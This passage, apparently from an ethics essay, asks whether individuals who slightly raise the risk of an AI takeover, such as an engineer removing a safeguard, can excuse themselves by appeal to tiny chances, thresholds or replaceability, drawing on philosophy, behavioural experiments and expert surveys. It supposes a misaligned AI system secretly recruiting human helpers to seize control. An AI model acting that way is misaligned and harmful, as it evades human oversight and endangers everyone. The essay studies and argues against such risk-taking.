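This estimate is a thousand times the 800 expected deaths from the engineer's act because it assumes that a plan is under way and that only a shortage of helpers could stop it. If the chance that both are true is one in a thousand, the added risk falls to one in ten million and the expected deaths fall to 800.

One person's help can matter more when many others are helping. Suppose a plan that would kill 8 billion people succeeds once enough people join, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. If 9,000 people have joined without success, the number needed must be between 9,001 and 10,000, so the next person to join has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. The expected toll of joining is therefore 8 million deaths.

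### When a threshold is far away

Kagan's shopper has no idea how close the butcher is to ordering another crate. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, objects that people often know enough to be sure they aren't near a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and for years has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

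A customer could therefore trigger the printing of 5,000 more shirts, but the chance is far lower than the 1 in 5,000 that Kagan's reasoning seems to imply, because sales have never come close to 18,001. The unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs small changes in demand. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of buffers, so one person's purchase has almost no expected effect on how many chickens farmers raise.

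A takeover plan could also be far from its threshold. Suppose it needs at least 10,000 helpers, and someone thinking of joining expects about 5,000 others. The number of expected deaths their help adds depends on how reliable that estimate is. If the possible numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 9,999 others will help is so small that one more helper adds less than a trillionth of an expected death. If the standard deviation is 2,500, the chance is about 1 in 46,000, and one more helper adds about 170,000 expected deaths. Someone who trusts the narrower estimate but gives the wider one even a 1 percent chance of being right still has to count about 1,700 expected deaths.

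The best reply to Budolfson also depends on how little people know. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, start from an economic estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The effect of a million purchases is the sum of their individual effects, so on average a purchase adds 0.76 of a chicken. Some purchases might still add almost nothing, but shoppers can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even a shopper who was 95 percent sure that Americans would eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens that year should expect one purchase to add at least 0.68 of a chicken.

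Isaacs and colleagues also deny that waste alone creates a buffer. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell will still order fewer when it expects to sell fewer. Messages getting lost between the shop and the farm don't create a buffer either. If only one message in a hundred gets through, the effect of one purchase and the effect of a million purchases both shrink to a hundredth. In the same way, if a takeover plan has only a 1 percent chance of getting past the police, the risk added by each helper and the risk added by all 10,000 together are both a hundredth of what they would otherwise be.

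Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, adds that Budolfson's argument depends on other people's behaviour being stable or predictable. But a shopper wondering whether to give up chicken for moral reasons should suspect that others are wondering the same.

The evidence about chickens doesn't carry over directly to takeovers, because nobody has seen what happens when thousands more people help with one. But a helper also has nothing like Richard's years of steady sales to go on. People working on a takeover in secret wouldn't publish how many of them there were, and nobody knows how many helpers a takeover would need.

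Kagan accepts that reliable information could make a purchase harmless. He imagines a pressure group that phones a shopper and proves that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. An AI system could similarly assure its recruits that it already has plenty of helpers. A recruit should ask why the system is still recruiting, especially as every extra person could expose the plan. It may be recruiting spares in case others drop out, but then there is some chance that it will need them.

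### Harms that build up gradually

If there is no threshold, a person has no chance of crossing one, even if they know nothing about other people's behaviour. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky adapts an example of Parfit's in which ten thousand men lie in a desert, in pain from thirst. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart for the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Together, the pints would end the men's pain, but one drop more or less seems too little to change how anyone feels.

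Kagan thinks that many acts cannot together hurt someone if no single act changes how that person feels. If a torture machine had a thousand switches, and we could ask the victim at every setting whether it hurts, the answer would be no with every switch off and yes with every switch on. Somewhere in between, the answer has to change. The change may be slight, such as the victim reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10, but it would still be a difference in how the victim feels.

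This resembles the paradox of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet heaps exist. According to Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Nefsky replies that the paradox needs to be solved, and that Kagan can't simply use it to prove that a sharp boundary exists. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, takes a position between them, arguing that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, but that people may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold might do no morally relevant harm.

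Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, thinks the vagueness is usually in our words. "In pain" is a vague description, but the pain itself can increase by exact amounts. He also thinks a threshold can depend on luck and still exist. The number of fish a village can take before the stock collapses may depend on unpredictable chance events, but some extra catch would still trigger the collapse.

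The number of helpers a takeover needs would depend on luck in the same way. It might also be vague whether people had lost control of the world, since they could lose it over many years, and each contribution might then make the loss slightly more complete or bring it slightly closer. But whether 8 billion people are dead is hardly vague, so Nefsky's objection is of little use to someone who adds to the risk of killing them.

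In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises another objection to judging acts by their expected harm. Ms. Lavish takes a pleasure drive in her SUV most Sundays and lives extravagantly in other ways. Ms. Green hardly ever drives, but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one trip by each woman produces the same emissions and the same enjoyment, anyone judging by expected harm has to condemn both trips or neither, and neither verdict seems right to Nefsky.

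The calculation would also imply that removing a safeguard is equally harmful whether the engineer was habitually careless or had spent years making systems safer. This is easier to accept than the conclusion about Ms. Green, because a good record seems a poor excuse for adding 800 expected deaths.

### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it, so she doesn't conclude that people may do as they like. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she points out that voters often feel they are making real progress towards electing a candidate, even though they don't think their own vote will decide the result. She thinks they are right to feel this way.

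On her account, an act can help bring about an outcome as long as the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. While the cart in the desert is filling, the men may end up with too little water, so adding a pint can help. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow. By the same test, a person would be helping a takeover whenever the plan could still fail for lack of people, even if that person had no chance of being decisive.

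Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that if people do have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets a stricter condition. He thinks people are obliged to contribute to a good outcome only if they can raise its probability to an appropriate extent.

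It is also unclear how much weight to give to contributing to an outcome that would have happened anyway. If this mattered as much as causing the whole outcome, casting a single vote would be an enormous responsibility, but if it mattered very little, a modest bonus might outweigh it. This uncertainty doesn't matter for the engineer, whose act adds a one-in-ten-million risk and so makes a difference in expectation.

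### When someone else would do it

Even an act with a large effect can make no difference to the outcome if someone else would otherwise have done the same, a claim called replaceability. In a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, another scientist will take it. Venkatesh points out that Kagan's argument doesn't help here. Filling the job makes a large difference, but George's acceptance doesn't make the job any more likely to be filled if someone is certain to take it.

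The reasoning is sound in some cases. Parfit imagines someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that somebody else will save the life if they don't. They should save the arm.

If the replacement isn't certain, the added risk is

(1 − chance of replacement) × risk added if nobody steps in

If there is a 90 percent chance that someone equally able would step in, the added risk falls only to a tenth of its size. The 800,000 expected deaths become 80,000, and the engineer's 800 become 80. The engineer would have to be more than 99.875 percent sure of being replaced to bring the 800 below one expected death.

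People are most likely to be replaceable when they compete for the same work. Venkatesh describes clothing manufacturers who would lose orders to harsher rivals if they treated their workers better. Another example is a national cap on carbon emissions that lets companies trade permits. If one household uses less energy, its supplier needs fewer permits, and another company can buy the spare ones and emit the same amount. AI companies reason similarly about their competitors.

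The claim that someone else would do the job anyway is less convincing when few people could do it. Many engineers might be able to write a given program, but perhaps only three have permission to switch off a particular safeguard, and the other two may be more cautious.

A replacement may also be less skilled. If there is a 90 percent chance that a replacement would step in and add only half as much risk, the engineer's act still adds 440 expected deaths. But Venkatesh mentions that George's rival might do even more dangerous research, in which case George could reduce the harm by taking the job. That would justify working slowly or keeping safeguards in place, but not doing exactly what the rival would have done.

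Finding a replacement also takes time. Suppose someone is certain to replace the engineer, but only after a week. If refusing only delays a takeover by a week, it saves about 15 years of life in expectation, spread across everyone alive. That is far less than the 32,000 years it would save if nobody replaced the engineer. But if there is a 1 percent chance that someone uses the extra week to stop the plan for good, refusing also prevents eight expected deaths.

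If a plan needs a hundred people with access to certain computers and only a hundred are willing, whoever replaces the engineer leaves another position empty.

Refusing can also set an example. If ten colleagues hear about it and each becomes one percentage point less likely to remove a similar safeguard, that prevents 0.1 removals on average, assuming nobody would replace them. The engineer's own refusal has the same average effect when there is a 90 percent chance that someone else will remove the safeguard instead.

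### Whether it is wrong to take part anyway

Kagan holds that someone who judges acts only by their results has no objection to an act known to have no bad results. This would apply if a replacement were certain, and just as quick and capable, but many people would still object.

In an example from Parfit, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The man would have died even if one of them had not fired, so if we judge each shot only by the difference it makes, neither person did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act itself harms no one.

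Two engineers could each remove one of the two keys that keep a safeguard locked, when removing either key is enough to disable it. Each could offer the excuse that the other would have disabled it anyway, and both would be right, but only because neither refused.

It is hard to decide who belongs to the group. The man would also have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Nefsky reports that he later admitted his principles left out some of the acts he wanted to condemn, those that make no difference by themselves.

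The philosopher Christopher Kutz looks at intentions instead. As Nefsky explains his view, people who act intending to do their part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does. This would cover a helper who wants AI systems to take control and joins others working towards it. It wouldn't cover an engineer who only wants to meet a deadline and would be horrified by a takeover, just as it doesn't cover drivers who pollute the air without a shared plan.

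Nefsky doubts that taking part in a group's harmful activity is enough to make a person's act wrong, even if that person is committed to helping. In Kutz's example, two friends are having a picnic, and one ruins some flowers by spreading the blanket over them while the other is fetching drinks. The second friend may owe the gardener an apology, but did nothing wrong. A person can therefore be accountable for what a group does without having acted wrongly. Nefsky recognizes that people's intuitions differ when the group's whole purpose is harmful.

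Another answer appeals to rights. Budolfson says that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights, even if the victim would have suffered just as much had that person not joined. That seems right when the person strikes the victim directly. It is harder to say whether an engineer violates anyone's rights by removing a safeguard when doing so only adds to a risk that others create. The answer may depend on what the engineer promised and whom the safeguard protects.

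### What a helper would need to know

The table lists what would have to be true for each excuse to reduce the expected harm to nearly zero. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of the two shooters could still condemn the helper in the last two rows.

| What the helper says | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| "My share of the harm is small." | Nothing would make this an excuse, because a share doesn't measure what the act changes. |
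| "Nobody could notice what I did." | The harm matters only if people feel it, and no single contribution changes what anyone feels. A risk of death doesn't fit this description. |
| "The plan has far too few helpers, or far more than it needs." | The helper has reliable estimates of how many people are helping and how many the plan needs. With 8 billion lives at stake, the chance of being decisive must be below one in 8 billion. |
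| "Someone else would do it." | A replacement is almost certain, would be as quick and effective, and isn't needed elsewhere in the plan. |

The engineer is unlikely to know how many other people are helping or how many a takeover would require. The engineer can more easily find out whether a colleague would remove the safeguard, by asking. But a colleague who hears why the engineer is reluctant may become reluctant too.

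## Doubt and distance used as excuses

Many of the reactions described so far could come from limits of the mind. Someone who can't picture 8 billion victims, or who rounds one in ten million down to zero, makes the same mistake whether or not they gain by it. People with a motive, though, discount a harm more when caring about it would mean giving something up. The engineer could ask whether a colleague would remove the safeguard anyway, but may prefer not to, since the answer could take away a convenient excuse.

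People may dismiss a risk because they have trouble grasping it or because they gain from dismissing it. To tell which, experimenters can show people the same risk twice, once when they have nothing to gain from dismissing it and once when they do. The distinction matters because clearer information might help people who have trouble grasping the risk, while people with a motive to dismiss it might avoid the information or find another excuse.

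### Risk as a reason to keep the money

Exley (2016) made this comparison with 100 Stanford students in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*. The students first showed how large a donation to the American Red Cross they valued as much as $10 for themselves. The main analysis leaves out 42 students who wouldn't give up $10 even to get the Red Cross $30, and one whose answers were inconsistent. Among the other 57, the median answer was $16.

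The students then valued lotteries that had a 5 to 95 percent chance of paying either the student $10 or the Red Cross the sum that student considered equivalent, and otherwise paid nothing. In some choices, the alternative was a smaller, certain sum for the same recipient. Students had no use for an excuse in these choices, because they weren't choosing between money for themselves and money for the Red Cross. In other choices, they chose between a lottery for the Red Cross and certain money for themselves, or between a lottery for themselves and certain money for the Red Cross.

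When students had nothing to gain, they valued a lottery for the Red Cross 8 percent less if it had a 5 percent chance of paying nothing. When they could take certain money for themselves instead, the same risk made them value it 32 percent less. At those rates, the median student would value a 95 percent chance of $16 for the Red Cross the same as a certain $14.72 for the Red Cross. Since the student values $16 for the Red Cross the same as $10 for themselves, that lottery should be worth $9.20 to them, but they would give it up for $6.80.

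The students also became more willing to gamble with their own money when the alternative was a certain sum for the Red Cross. A 50 percent chance of getting nothing normally halved the value they put on their own lottery, but in this case it lowered the value by only 40 percent. The students may not have trusted the Red Cross, or the experimenter, to deliver the money, but distrust of the charity can't explain this result. A wish to keep the money explains both this result and the earlier one. Exley found the same pattern in a smaller study, in which students chose between money for themselves and money for another participant.

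These students were deciding whether to give, not whether to cause harm, and they knew the exact odds. The result applies most directly to an engineer who thinks a safeguard will probably work and seizes on the small chance that it won't. It is weaker evidence about how people treat a one-in-ten-million risk, which many people would ignore even with nothing to gain. A motive may have more influence on a helper's estimate of the risk, since nobody can tell them the true figure.

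### Choosing not to find out

People can also protect an excuse by avoiding the facts. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. Their choice also determined what another person received, and a coin toss had decided which of two sets of payments applied:

| | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
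|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other person | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other person |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other person | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other person |

When participants knew that their interests conflicted with another person's, 74 percent gave up a dollar so that the other person would get $5. Other participants didn't know whether their interests conflicted, but could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 percent of them chose without looking. Among all the participants who had the button, only 37 percent picked the fair option when interests did conflict.

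Without looking, choosing A does the other person no harm on average, because either option gives them an even chance of $1 or $5. The harm comes from not looking. A participant who looked, and chose B only when interests conflicted, would give up 50 cents on average and raise the other person's average payment by

1/2 × ($5 − $1) = $2

An engineer who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the safeguard does nothing may be in a similar position. If an afternoon of reading the documentation would settle the question, nine times out of ten the engineer would learn that the safeguard could safely be removed. But removing it without reading the documentation still adds the 800 expected deaths. Like the participants who didn't click, an engineer who skips the reading already knows that there is a risk, and so still counts as a helper.

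Some participants may have been too lazy to click or in a hurry to finish. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this by replacing the button with two folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that didn't. Both took the same effort to open, and the researchers couldn't tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53 percent opened the folder that hid the payments, and all of them took the $6. When interests conflicted, 78 percent of participants who knew the payments chose the fair option, compared with 22 percent of those who had to decide whether to find out. Only 27 people made decisions, so these percentages are rough.

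Larger samples support the basic result. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) found that 1,492 of 3,332 people in 14 studies, or 45 percent, stayed ignorant. The rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions, puts the average at 40 percent and estimates that the option of staying ignorant reduces altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

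It is harder to show that people stay ignorant in order to have an excuse. The American Council on Science and Health's *Willful Ignorance* describes a test in the meta-analysis meant to separate this motive from inattention. If people miss the information only through inattention, those who look should be about as generous as people who receive it automatically, but if selfish people avoid it on purpose, those who look should be more generous. The results were consistent with excuse-seeking, but the test assumes that attentive people are no more generous than inattentive ones, which may be false.

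Grossman and Hua suggest that inattention may explain a sizable part of the ignorance. Small changes in design also make a large difference. In one study, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. Some studies in Norway, and others involving donations or trust, found no effect. *What's moral wiggle room* (2024), a critique, argues that the findings disagree partly because researchers never stated the idea as a precise theory, so different studies test different things.

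According to Grossman and Hua, people avoid information more when they are under time pressure and when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. Both patterns could affect the engineer if there is a deadline and the risk is one in ten million. To counter this, a company could use the effect of defaults by making engineers read what a safeguard is for before they can switch it off.

Organisations can also arrange for people not to find out about harm. Bandura described officials who avoid asking obvious questions so that they won't learn of wrongdoing by their subordinates. During the Iran affair, an American secretary of state told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know". A busy official might say the same for innocent reasons, which is partly why the arrangement is useful as an excuse.

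### When doubt makes people more careful

Doubt doesn't always encourage selfishness. *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behaviour* (Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes doubt about whether an act will lead to a bad outcome from doubt about how badly that outcome would affect someone. For example, a person with a cough may not know whether going to work will infect a colleague, or whether an infected colleague would be ill for a day or end up in hospital.

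In seven studies involving real money and hypothetical decisions about infectious disease, people were less considerate when they were unsure whether harm would happen at all, but more considerate when they were unsure how much the other person would suffer.

The engineer faces both kinds of doubt about a takeover. They don't know whether removing the safeguard will lead to one, or whether a takeover would kill everyone or leave most people alive. The studies suggest that the first doubt would make the engineer more careless and the second more careful. They don't show which effect would be stronger when the chance of harm is so small. Their participants could also at least picture a particular person suffering.

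The evidence on carbon emissions is closer to the engineer's case, because the harm is uncertain, delayed and spread across humanity. *Uncertainty about Carbon Impact and the Willingness to Avoid CO2 Emissions* (Pace, Imai and colleagues, 2023) looked for self-serving beliefs among 714 people. Participants could buy an imaginary product at a profit of up to £1.75, but each purchase caused real emissions. They had to work out the size of those emissions from a confusing display. Some did so before they knew about the purchase, when they had no reason to prefer a low answer, and others did so after they knew.

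Knowing about the profit made no detectable difference. Participants who studied the display before learning about the purchase estimated 62.7 on average, and the correct answer was 60. Those who already knew about the purchase guessed about two points higher, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A self-serving bias would have produced lower guesses. They also spent as long looking at the display and were about as likely to buy the product.

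In a companion experiment with 1,505 people, participants could avoid a tedious task by buying a computer code that caused emissions. About 69 percent bought it, both when the emissions were certain to be 4 kilograms and when they could be 0, 4 or 8 kilograms, averaging 4. These participants would give up about £2.70 to prevent 4 kilograms of emissions and £4 to prevent 20 kilograms. In the formula where concern grows more slowly than harm, these amounts imply an exponent of about 0.24, close to the 0.22 for the risk from drinking water. Participants responded weakly to the size of the harm, as we would expect from a cognitive limit, but they didn't use uncertainty about the harm as an excuse to pollute.

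Exley's students knew the odds and only had to give a small risk more weight, whereas the carbon participants could fool themselves only by misreading a display that had a correct answer. Grossman and Hua cite work by Exley and Judd Kessler that did find self-serving mistakes in a variety of other confusing decisions. No display can show the engineer the true risk of a takeover, and a promotion is worth far more than £1.75. Self-interest could therefore bias the engineer's judgment more easily, but these differences aren't evidence that it does.

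### Suppressing compassion to avoid its cost

Motives might also affect what people feel. Cameron and Payne (2011) argued in *Escaping Affect* that people hold back their feelings because they expect the needs of a large group to overwhelm them. On this view, people who seem numb to mass suffering can feel compassion but are avoiding it.

In their first experiment, 120 participants read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, a region of Sudan torn by civil war. Some expected to be asked for a donation later, and others expected only to describe their feelings. Those who expected the request felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while the rest felt more for the eight. If people were simply unable to feel for groups, everyone should have been affected, so the result seemed to be strong evidence of a motive.

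*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) repeated the experiment with the original materials and 1,177 participants, and the result did not replicate. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and expecting to be asked for money did not change the size of that difference (partial eta squared = .000). Their moods also worsened more after they saw eight children, which would be surprising if they were successfully shutting out their feelings.

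The researchers also noticed a flaw in the original design. All participants, including those who weren't supposed to be thinking about donations, had to rate how appropriate it was to give money to the children. Moving this question to the beginning or end of the questionnaire didn't reproduce the original result.

This failed replication counts against Cameron and Payne's explanation, but it doesn't support the rival theory that people are unable to feel for large groups. Both theories try to explain why compassion falls as the number of victims grows, and here it rose with the number of children. That fits the other large replications, which found little sign that concern falls as victims are added. The replication covered only one of Cameron and Payne's three experiments, and people may still suppress their feelings in situations more distressing than an online survey. For now, it would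 be a mistake to assume that a helper who feels little about 8 billion deaths must be suppressing their feelings.

### Harm at one remove

People judge a harm less severely when it is a side effect of an act. Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated part of a 2002 study by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron. In one case, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver, which is against the rules. The official can lower the patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20, and the patient loses the liver either way. In the other case, a zookeeper can stop a parasite by poisoning five animal species that carry it, or by poisoning the parasite with something that also wipes out five species.

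The replication used 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online. Both groups tended to think the direct method worse. The paper's summary gives an effect of 0.46 to 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 in the original study. Among the Americans, however, the effect was only 0.24 for the liver case and 0.36 for the zoo case. More of them thought the direct method worse than thought the indirect method worse, by 15 percentage points for the liver and 26 for the zoo.

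Participants' reasons included the probability of harm. In the original study, people who thought one method was more likely to cause harm also tended to judge it more wrong, with a correlation of 0.47, and the replication supported this link. Yet the zookeeper was certain to lose five species with either method. Some people may have misjudged the probability and condemned the direct method as a result, while others may have disliked the direct method first and then looked for a reason. The correlation can't show which came first.

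These participants had nothing to gain, so their preference wasn't an excuse for anything they had done, but it could become one. An engineer who removes a safeguard harms people only if an AI system then does something harmful, so removing it feels less like killing than poisoning a well does, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

Delay can also make it easier for people to agree to do good. When Andreoni and Serra-Garcia asked participants to give $5 to charity, more agreed if they would pay a week later than if they would pay at once. The researchers explain this partly by people's concern for their image, since someone who agrees can feel generous before paying. An engineer might get similar comfort from promising to restore the safeguard after the release. But the experiment delayed the donor's payment, not the benefit to the charity, so it doesn't show that people use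 a harm's remoteness as an excuse for causing it.

### Companies that disputed the harm

Laboratory stakes are small, but some companies have had to explain away thousands of deaths. *Moral Disengagement in the Corporate World* (White, Bandura and Bero, 2009) examined internal documents and public statements from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silica industries. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, can cause liver cancer, and silica dust scars the lungs of people who breathe it at work. The researchers looked for the mechanisms in Bandura's theory and found companies in all four industries that disputed the harm or made it seem smaller.

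These harms are much like the one a helper might cause. Lung cancer usually appears decades after someone starts smoking, most smokers never get it, and the cause of a particular case is often impossible to prove. A company can use each of these facts to argue that nobody has proved its product dangerous.

The documents show what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed or felt. In 1969 someone at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product". The writer was planning to create doubt in other people and may not have felt any. Minimizing consequences, in Bandura's sense, eases a person's own conscience, but a company can publish the same claims to protect its sales or on a lawyer's advice. A junior employee who read those claims might sincerely believe that the danger was unproven.

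The choice of industries also limits what we can conclude from the record. All four had products or materials whose dangers are now well established, so their past doubts look like excuses. A company that disputed a harm and turned out to be right would not appear on such a list, although its early memos might have been similar.

Better evidence would come from checking whether a company judged studies that found its product dangerous more strictly than studies that found it safe. It would also help to compare the estimates its scientists made before and after they learned what a bad result would cost, as in the carbon experiment. An AI company could collect that evidence by having engineers write down how much risk a safeguard prevents before anyone tells them how long it will delay the release.

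## How helpers could come to treat takeover risk as negligible

Some people who help an AI takeover might want one to happen. Unlike the lead and tobacco companies, they would not need to dispute the harm, because they would think it worth causing. Discounting can explain only the actions of people who would rather avoid a takeover but contribute to the risk anyway.

### Builders, task-doers and allies

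Builders develop advanced AI while accepting some risk of a takeover. An example is an engineer who removes a safeguard to meet a deadline. Builders usually work for a company and within the law, and most of what their systems do may be useful.

Task-doers carry out jobs for a particular AI system that they suspect is misaligned, perhaps because the jobs pay well or look harmless. Suppose a task-doer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system would seize control if it could, a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would succeed if it tried, and a one-in-2,000 chance that its success would depend on this task. The task then adds

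1/5 × 1/1,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/10,000,000

to the risk of a takeover, the same as the engineer's act. The task-doer can truthfully say that the system is probably safe, that it would almost certainly fail, and that the task almost certainly doesn't matter. But the calculation already allows for all of this and still gives 800 expected deaths. Someone who rounds any one of these chances down to zero gets zero for the whole product, so a long chain of doubts gives people more opportunities to make that mistake.

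Allies want the AI system to win. An ally who thinks a takeover would be good sees raising its probability by one in ten million as a small benefit, so they have no harm to discount. A task-doer could also become an ally, for example by taking work from a system for the money and growing attached to it. Discounting may explain why that person started, but not why they continued.

### How 800 expected deaths can feel like less than one

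When concern grows more slowly than the number of victims, it matters whether a person allows for the small probability before or after reacting to the deaths. As an illustration, suppose that concern grows as the square root of the number of deaths. A helper who first imagines everyone dying, and then allows for how unlikely that is, gets

√8,000,000,000 = about 89,000

89,000 × 1/10,000,000 = about 0.009

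The act feels less than a hundredth as bad as one death. A helper who works out the expected deaths first gets

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800

√800 = about 28

and feels as if 28 people will die. These two helpers believe the same things about the risk and react to deaths in the same way. Only the order of the steps differs, yet one of them feels about 3,000 times as much concern as the other. On the flatter curve for war deaths, the difference is nearly 60,000-fold.

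The order matters less when a person adds more risk:

| Added risk | Expected deaths | Felt deaths, reacting to the total first | Felt deaths, multiplying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 0.009 | 28 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.9 | 280 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 89 | 2,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 890 | 8,900 |

A chief executive whose decision adds a whole percentage point to the risk of takeover would feel strong concern. The people most likely to feel none are those who each add very little, and there could be many of them.

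Delay and replaceability have much smaller effects in this example. Suppose the takeover would happen in 2040, the helper discounts future deaths by 3 percent a year, and there is a 90 percent chance that someone else would have done the same thing. The 800 expected deaths shrink to 53, which is still a lot of people. Even if the helper also exaggerates small probabilities as prospect theory's formula predicts, the 0.009 rises only to about 1.3, far below 28.

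All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured how people feel about 8 billion deaths, and estimates of the exponent vary greatly with the wording of the question. Many helpers would never do such a calculation. But the example shows how someone could accept every fact about the risk and still feel that almost nothing is at stake.

### What AI researchers think the risk is

Whether builders discount the risk depends partly on how large they believe it is. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers is still often cited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so some of them must have given very high figures. In the same survey, 38 percent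 saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. The results depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

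The 2023 answers are also old for a field that has changed so quickly. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says a further round took place in 2024 and its results are coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 researchers as its human comparison. Its own figure is the median answer of 241 AI models, so it doesn't measure what the people building them believe.

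More recent panels answered different questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5 percent if nobody took extra precautions. But this included harm from people misusing AI, and the threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The two figures for the period to 2030 differ about 70-fold. Different definitions of catastrophe may explain some of the gap, but it would be rash to quote either figure as the expert view.

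People can also worry about AI without worrying most about extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Yet when a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, existential threats were not the main answer, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation). Someone can want to slow AI down for other reasons, and someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can worry more about a harm that seems certain.

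A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent can't excuse their work by saying that a takeover is too unlikely to matter. But that is the risk from everyone's work combined, and the researcher may think their own work adds almost nothing to it. A survey would reveal more about discounting if each researcher estimated both the total risk and their own contribution, then said how much added risk would make them stop.

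### Builders who say the danger is real

Some AI developers publicly give high estimates of the risk. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express more fear elsewhere.

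Anthropic's head of alignment science replied that AI could indeed kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25 percent as a chance of human extinction, a narrower and worse outcome.

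Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages have no data behind them and make a guess sound scientific. This is a fair warning against treating 10 percent as a measurement. But the people who give that figure may still believe it, and a sincere guess is enough to raise the question of why they carry on.

Some people may accept a prediction without letting it affect what they do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass humans at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". They may be discounting the risk, but they may equally see nothing useful to do differently, since an academic who changes jobs doesn't stop a company from training its next model. They may also expect AI to surpass humans without expecting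 humans to lose control of it.

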